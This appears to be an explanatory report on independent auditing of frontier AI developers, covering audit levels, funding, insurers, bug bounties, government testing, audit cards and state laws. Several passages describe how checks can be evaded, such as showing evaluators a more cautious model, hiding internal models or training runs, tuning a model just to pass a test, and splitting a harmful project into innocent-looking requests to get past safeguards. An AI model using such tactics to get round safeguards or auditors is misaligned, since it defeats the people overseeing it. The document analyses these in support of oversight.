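Almost any industry should be able to stop an auditor's fee from depending on its findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends this for AI, and *Outsider Oversight* (2022) favours having a regulator choose the auditors or a central fund pay them. METR already takes no money from AI companies, though it depends on them for access.

Re-measurement is harder to copy. In Gujarat, each pollutant had an agreed measurement method and a legal limit, and a second inspector could repeat the reading within days. Such checks are unusual even outside AI. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* notes that researchers generally cannot observe whether auditors are telling the truth.

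The method could work for some AI claims that are similar enough to pollution readings. If a developer reports scores on fixed tests, an outsider with the same model, questions and tools could rerun a random fifth of the tests. The settings would have to match, because honest testers can get very different results, as METR and Anthropic did when they tested the same model on overlapping sets of AI research tasks. Gujarat's bonus formula would count such a gap as an auditor's error, even if it came from a difference in elicitation.

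Other claims cannot be checked by measuring again. Anthropic relied largely on the judgment of experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 when it concluded that the model could not replace a world-leading weapons specialist. A second panel could repeat the exercise, but if it disagreed, no independent measurement would show which panel was right.

Gujarat's auditors had adequate instruments but little reason to use them. An honest AI auditor may still lack a good test, and changing who pays would not fix that. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns that auditors may pass too much because they do not know about some risks or how to test for them.

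Random assignment also works best with many auditors and many clients. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and probably few outsiders have the skills to test them, so a developer could soon get to know every auditor it might be assigned. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports the objection that complex companies may be better off keeping an auditor who knows them, and the economist Andrew Metrick's reply, which suggests random assignments lasting about five years. Such long assignments would suit AI developers, since METR needed eleven weeks at Anthropic to study a single question. The auditor would have time to learn how the company works, and the company could not dismiss the auditor for an unwelcome finding.

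Plants knew when their auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls harder that day. Similarly, a developer could give evaluators a more cautious version of a model than the one it sells. Outsiders could detect this by testing the public service without warning, much as the colleges made surprise visits to plants, but only after release.

Honest audits reduced pollution in Gujarat because the board could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and the plants most exposed to those penalties responded. California's SB 53 requires AI developers to publish their risk assessments, but it sets no maximum level of risk comparable to a pollution limit. The public would learn more from an accurate audit of an AI model, but the audit would change the developer's conduct only if customers, investors or officials acted on the findings.

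## Proposals for independent audits of AI companies

The British and US governments promote testing of AI, largely because they want more people to use it. Specialists in AI safety have proposed much more demanding audits, in which outsiders would read a company's private records and could contradict its public claims. Illinois has put part of that idea into law, but the audit requirement does not begin until 2028.

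### Assurance as a way to speed adoption

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) presents assurance both as a way to build confidence in AI and as an industry worth growing. Officials valued the British assurance market at £1.01 billion in 2024 and think it could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to the use of AI fall. They admit that the quality of assurance services is unclear, and cite a report suggesting that as many as 38% of tools for governing AI may use measures that could cause harm.

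Officials considered certifying individual auditors, certifying their methods and accrediting their firms. They chose to start with individuals, through a code of ethics, a list of skills and eventually a professional register. Under this approach, a good audit is one carried out by a qualified person. A sensible reason for starting there is that technical standards for AI are still forming, so certifying a method now could suggest agreement that does not exist. But a qualification gives auditors no reason to look hard for faults, and it gave none to the auditors in Gujarat, who also had to be certified.

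Officials left the certification of AI products out of the plan. They also found that companies often withhold information from auditors. Their first remedy is guidelines on sharing it, which give auditors no right of access. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, the trade body now leads the industry advisory group for this work, while a professional institute leads on certification.

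In the US AI Action Plan of July 2025, excerpted in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), the White House also says that slow adoption is holding back the benefits of AI, attributes this partly to distrust, and calls for a "try-first" culture. The plan describes rigorous evaluations as a "critical tool" for measuring reliability and performance in regulated industries, according to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. Georgetown University's CSET lists the main evaluation measures: guidelines for federal agencies that run their own evaluations, sites for testing systems in realistic conditions, and research on measurement.

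A good evaluation in this sense shows a buyer whether a system works for the buyer's purpose. A hospital that tests software before paying for it has good reason to look for faults. But the hospital sees only the product, so it can't find out whether the developer dropped an unfavourable test or keeps a more dangerous model for its own staff.

### Auditing the company as well as its models

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by Miles Brundage of the research institute AVERI and 47 others, proposes that outside experts use private information to check AI developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

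The auditors would examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can give a false impression of its developer in at least four ways.

- The auditor tests the flagship product, while a riskier internal model goes unexamined.
- The company loosens a filter or adds a tool after the audit.
- A model refuses harmful requests in a chat, but helps with the same task when other software splits it into steps.
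- The public service is secure, but a thief can copy the model from the company's research computers.

Brundage and his co-writers grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. The table lists their four levels and the cost of each, which they describe as very uncertain.

| Level and cost | Time and access | What an auditor might conclude | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
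| 1, limited: $300,000 to $600,000 | Weeks to a few months; the model with safeguards on or off, some documents, the company's own statements | A three-week test found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate: $1 million or more | Months; internal safety cases, decision records, samples of logs, interviews across the company | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rules this time | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs |
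| 3, high: several million dollars a year | Years; the model's inner workings, computing records, authority to examine any decision | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties |
| 4, very high: several million dollars a year | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | The company has kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

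They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first level 1 audits. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if investment began soon.

A hypothetical example shows why level 2 can't rule out fraud. A company lists 40 internal tests and has misreported the results of four. An auditor who reruns ten at random has a 70% chance of including at least one of the four. If the company instead leaves four tests with bad results off the list, the auditor won't find them even by rerunning every test on it.

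A level 3 auditor could look for undeclared work by comparing the computing power a company owns with the power its declared projects used. The auditor could demand an explanation for a gap of 8%, though the gap would not prove that the company had hidden anything. This method works better for detecting large training runs than for detecting acts that use almost no computing power, such as switching off one safety feature or carrying a model out of the building on a memory stick.

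### Safeguards, and what a company gains

The proposal bars lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit. It also calls for waiting periods when people move between companies and auditors, public disclosure of financial ties, and standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. For level 3, someone other than the company must pay the auditor.

Accountants often treat a client as a threat to a firm's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. This limit fits the AI industry badly because few companies build frontier models, and a firm whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven to stay below 15%. According to the proposal, the limit may have to be higher, or auditors may need other kinds of work.

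Another safeguard is for the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as buyers in Grossman's and Milgrom's models do when a seller stays silent. Unlike many real buyers, the auditor knows that the company is withholding something, because the company has refused a specific request.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also presents audits as a way for companies to gain acceptance. A company that passes a rigorous audit could win government contracts, reassure business customers, get insurance more easily, and have evidence in court that it took reasonable care. Some of the proposal's writers work for organisations that assess AI companies or insure AI risks, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, so their employers could gain from more demand for audits. These interests don't make the proposal wrong, but they make it important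 that a careless company cannot obtain the same benefits as a careful one.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people. The clearest danger is legal protection. If a shallow audit shielded a company from lawsuits, the company would want the shallowest audit that qualified, and people it harmed would lose their legal remedy. Brundage et al. share this concern and want any such shield to be very narrow.

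Published findings may also look better than what auditors first found, because the proposal lets companies fix problems before publication. If auditors found serious faults at four of ten companies and those four then repaired them, readers might see ten favourable reports. The reports would be accurate and the public safer if the repairs were real. But a company might only have adjusted its model to pass the auditor's test, much like the developer that retests until it gets a pass. A report that described the original fault and the repair would let readers judge which had happened.

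### Cost, leaks and empty formalities

Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest developers. A level 2 audit priced at $1 million would take 0.2% of the revenue of a company that earned $500 million a year. The objection is stronger for a start-up, which might give up on a product because it couldn't afford the audit, and this is a reason to exempt small companies unless their models are unusually dangerous.

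Leaks are a more serious concern, because a stolen model or a description of a secret training method could be worth far more than the audit. Other industries let small teams read sensitive documents on the company's premises under strict confidentiality agreements. Software can also let an evaluator test a model without seeing it or revealing the questions to the developer. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried such a system, though only on small models not in commercial use.

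Qualified auditors are also scarce. Brundage and his colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. If each audit took ten specialists six months, 300 specialists could complete 60 a year, which is more than enough for the few leading companies. But very few of them understand both biological weapons and language models, many already work for governments, and former employees of AI companies often own shares in them. The proposal would let former employees who own shares advise on narrow technical questions under a lead auditor with no financial stake.

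An audit can also become a formality. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, approved the energy company's accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* points out that Andersen collapsed too, and argues that auditors put their reputations at stake. But that risk did not make Andersen stop the fraud. The U.S. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, and the proposal calls for a similar body for AI. This body could have a second team repeat an audit, and withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work.

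Such a body might become too close to the industry. Under the proposal, many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing, and several governments could appoint and remove them. This would reduce the risk but not remove it, since accountancy still struggles with conflicts of interest after the reforms.

AI also changes faster than most things that auditors examine. The central worry in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* is that systems are evolving faster than methods for evaluating them. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and its successor in November, so an annual report on one model would soon be out of date. The proposal is to check slow-changing matters such as management once or twice a year, review major releases as they happen, and monitor the public service automatically. A certificate would lapse after a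 material change, but nobody has yet agreed how large a change must be to count as material.

### Other ways to arrange a check

The main designs differ in who has power over the check.

| Design | Who selects the checker | Who pays | What the checker sees | Who controls publication | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 audit | Usually the company, on standard terms | Often the company | Private records, staff, models without safeguards | Company publishes a summary that the auditor certifies as fair | Repairs; possible loss of certificate or contracts |
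| Insurer's audit | Insurer | Insurer, out of premiums | Whatever the insurer requires before giving cover | Insurer and company | Higher premium or no cover |
| Protected outside research | Researchers themselves | Grants or employers | The public product | Researchers, after warning the company | Publicity and pressure to repair |
| Reward for each flaw | Anyone may take part | Company | Usually the public product | Depends on the company's terms | Payment and, ideally, repair |
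| Government testing | Government | Taxpayers | What the company agrees or the law requires | Government, often with the company | Private advice, or restrictions where the law allows |

An insurer seems a promising funder of audits because it loses money if it underestimates a risk, but its losses are capped at the policy limit. Suppose an insurer covers an AI company for up to $50 million in claims a year. One flaw has a 20% chance each year of causing $20 million in claims, so it costs the insurer $4 million a year on average. Another has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, which costs society $10 million a year on average but costs the insurer only $50,000. The insurer would gain from paying $1 million for an audit that would find the first flaw, but not from paying the same for one that would find only the second.

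Supporters can reply that insurers would still improve everyday safety. Brundage and his co-writers expect insurers to be more useful for ordinary risks in the use of AI than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. They also suggest paying auditors from an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator. Either would resemble the central pool in Gujarat and would not be subject to an insurer's limit. They don't choose between these options because there is little evidence comparing them.

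#### Protected research and rewards for flaws

Outside researchers can find faults that an invited auditor would miss. For example, a researcher may want to know whether a company notices when someone splits a harmful project among several accounts so that each request looks innocent. Academics have shown that this tactic can work, and investigators have since found attackers using it. For a valid result, the researcher has to test the company's defences as an ordinary customer, without special access, and may have to break the terms of service.

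A company could respond to outside testing by closing the researcher's account or suing. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a safe harbour (legal protection for people who test in good faith) and a promise not to suspend their accounts. Because a criminal caught in the act could claim to be doing research, the protection would depend on conditions such as reporting the flaw responsibly and not misusing private data. The person claiming protection would have to show that they had met these conditions. Companies could offer most of this in their own terms without waiting for a new law.

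A small audit firm could be sued for far more than its fee, so it might turn down the riskiest systems. Giving auditors complete immunity would go too far, because if the law also protected the developer, an injured person might have nobody to sue.

Companies can also offer a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay anyone who finds a flaw. This is an unusually pure form of adversarial verification, since participants who find nothing earn nothing. The size of the reward affects what people look for, and smaller rewards attract people to flaws that are easier to find. If a search costs a researcher $5,000 in time and has a 2% chance of finding a certain flaw, the reward has to exceed $250,000 to make the search worthwhile.

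A month without reports to a bounty program provides little evidence of safety unless readers know how many people searched, how skilled they were and how much they could have earned. Bounties for public products also miss private decisions, such as a manager's choice to skip a safety review. To uncover these decisions, the proposal includes protected channels for whistleblowers and, at level 4, rewards for employees who reveal hidden computing or theft.

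#### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. Government testers don't depend on fees from the companies they test, and they can use classified information about threats. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, far more than its US counterpart.

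Governments have trouble hiring and keeping specialists, however, and a government that wants rapid adoption may not welcome a finding that delays it. Brundage et al. would leave most audits to private organisations while public authorities set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors. This would also keep any one institution from controlling all the checks.

Secrecy has limited what outsiders can learn from the US government's newest scheme. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly created no licensing requirement. But Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which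 returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of a model at the government's request.

As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). There are good reasons to hide test questions and details of possible attacks, but they don't justify withholding the rules of the scheme, such as who does the testing and what result would delay a release. Without those rules, the public can't tell whether a dangerous model would probably have failed the tests, so a release after government testing is weak evidence that the model is safe.

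### Audit cards

Readers can better judge any of these checks if they know the terms on which the checker worked. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard way to disclose those terms. An audit card would state who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the company or another body chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. It would also give reasons for the main choices and list assumptions and limitations.

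For example, a company might announce that outside experts had found no dangerous hacking ability in its model. A card could add that the experts had one week, tested the model only with its safeguards on, and were paid by the company. The announcement would still be true, but readers would give it much less weight.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully each disclosed such matters, from 0 (no disclosure) to 2 (a thorough account).

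| What the report disclosed | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators examined | 1.25 |
| How they examined it | 1.15 |
| Who they were | 0.75 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| How they were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

Seventeen of the 20 reports scored zero on how the evaluators were chosen and paid, and 13 scored zero on access. Many were developers' own reports, so questions about an outside auditor's pay may have seemed irrelevant. But reports from METR and the British institute also scored zero on selection and pay, so a developer's wish to look good can't be the whole explanation. METR disclosed much more in its later reviews of Anthropic.

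The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the tests. A weak evaluation could score 2 if its card described it honestly, and a company could fill in every heading with vague phrases. Confidentiality may also prevent a full answer. Staufer and colleagues suggest redacting sensitive details, which would at least show readers that something was missing. A card costs little compared with an audit, and readers can notice a blank beside "who paid?" more easily than an omission from a 200-page report.

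### Duties to publish and duties to be audited

Most current laws on frontier AI require companies to publish an account of their safety work but not to let anyone check it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the assess-and-disclose rules of California, New York and parts of the EU's AI Act with the independent verification that Illinois will require.

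| Place | Duty to publish or report | Duty to accept an outside check | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Signatories to the Code of Practice report to the AI Office and publish some summaries | Signatories must have independent external evaluations if they can find qualified assessors | The Code is voluntary |
| California | Safety frameworks and summaries of risk assessments | None | Publication law in force since January 2026; laws on auditors signed in September |
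| New York | Similar to California | None | Enacted in December 2025 and since amended |
| Illinois | Similar to California | Annual audit for developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Law starts in January 2027, audits in January 2028 |
| US federal government | No general law for frontier models | None; pre-release testing is officially voluntary | Bills in Congress, none enacted |

The EU's condition about finding assessors is reasonable while auditors are scarce, but a company that makes little effort to find one could use it as an excuse. The legal benefit of signing the Code still gives companies a reason to accept outside evaluation. When Brundage et al. described this benefit in January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

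California now regulates AI auditors but does not require AI companies to hire one. SB 813 became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), and requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verification organisations. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and forbids anyone outside it to offer or conduct an AI audit, the Transparency Coalition reports. Registration could keep out frauds but, depending on what counts as an audit, could also keep out useful critics. An earlier version of AB 1405, analysed by a California Assembly committee, covered only auditors working on behalf of someone else, which would have left independent researchers free to publish their own tests.

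Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its legislature has asked a commission to study licences for AI auditors and could consider a bill in early 2027.

The Illinois law, which the governor signed in July 2026, goes furthest. It requires developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It also sets rules on the auditor's access, on keeping records and on publishing results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Factories also hired their own auditors under Gujarat's old system, which let them shop for a lenient one.

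Another weakness is that companies write the standard they are audited against. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law closely follows California's structure, in which each developer writes its own safety framework. An auditor will probably be able to establish whether a company kept its promises, which would be valuable because readers can't easily learn this from a system card. But a company that promises little may pass more easily than one that promises a lot, and a company could weaken its framework before the audit.

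The penalties are small. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. A company that skipped its first audit would therefore risk a fine about equal to the estimated cost of a level 2 audit. The risk to its reputation might matter more, just as losing its permit mattered more to Cruise than the fines did.

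OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, calling it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that in September OpenAI also backed a federal plan to require outside reviews. A company might support such laws because it expects to pass, wants its rivals to bear the same costs, or thinks the checks are necessary. Its position on who should choose the auditor and what should happen after a failed audit would reveal more about its motives than its general support for audits.
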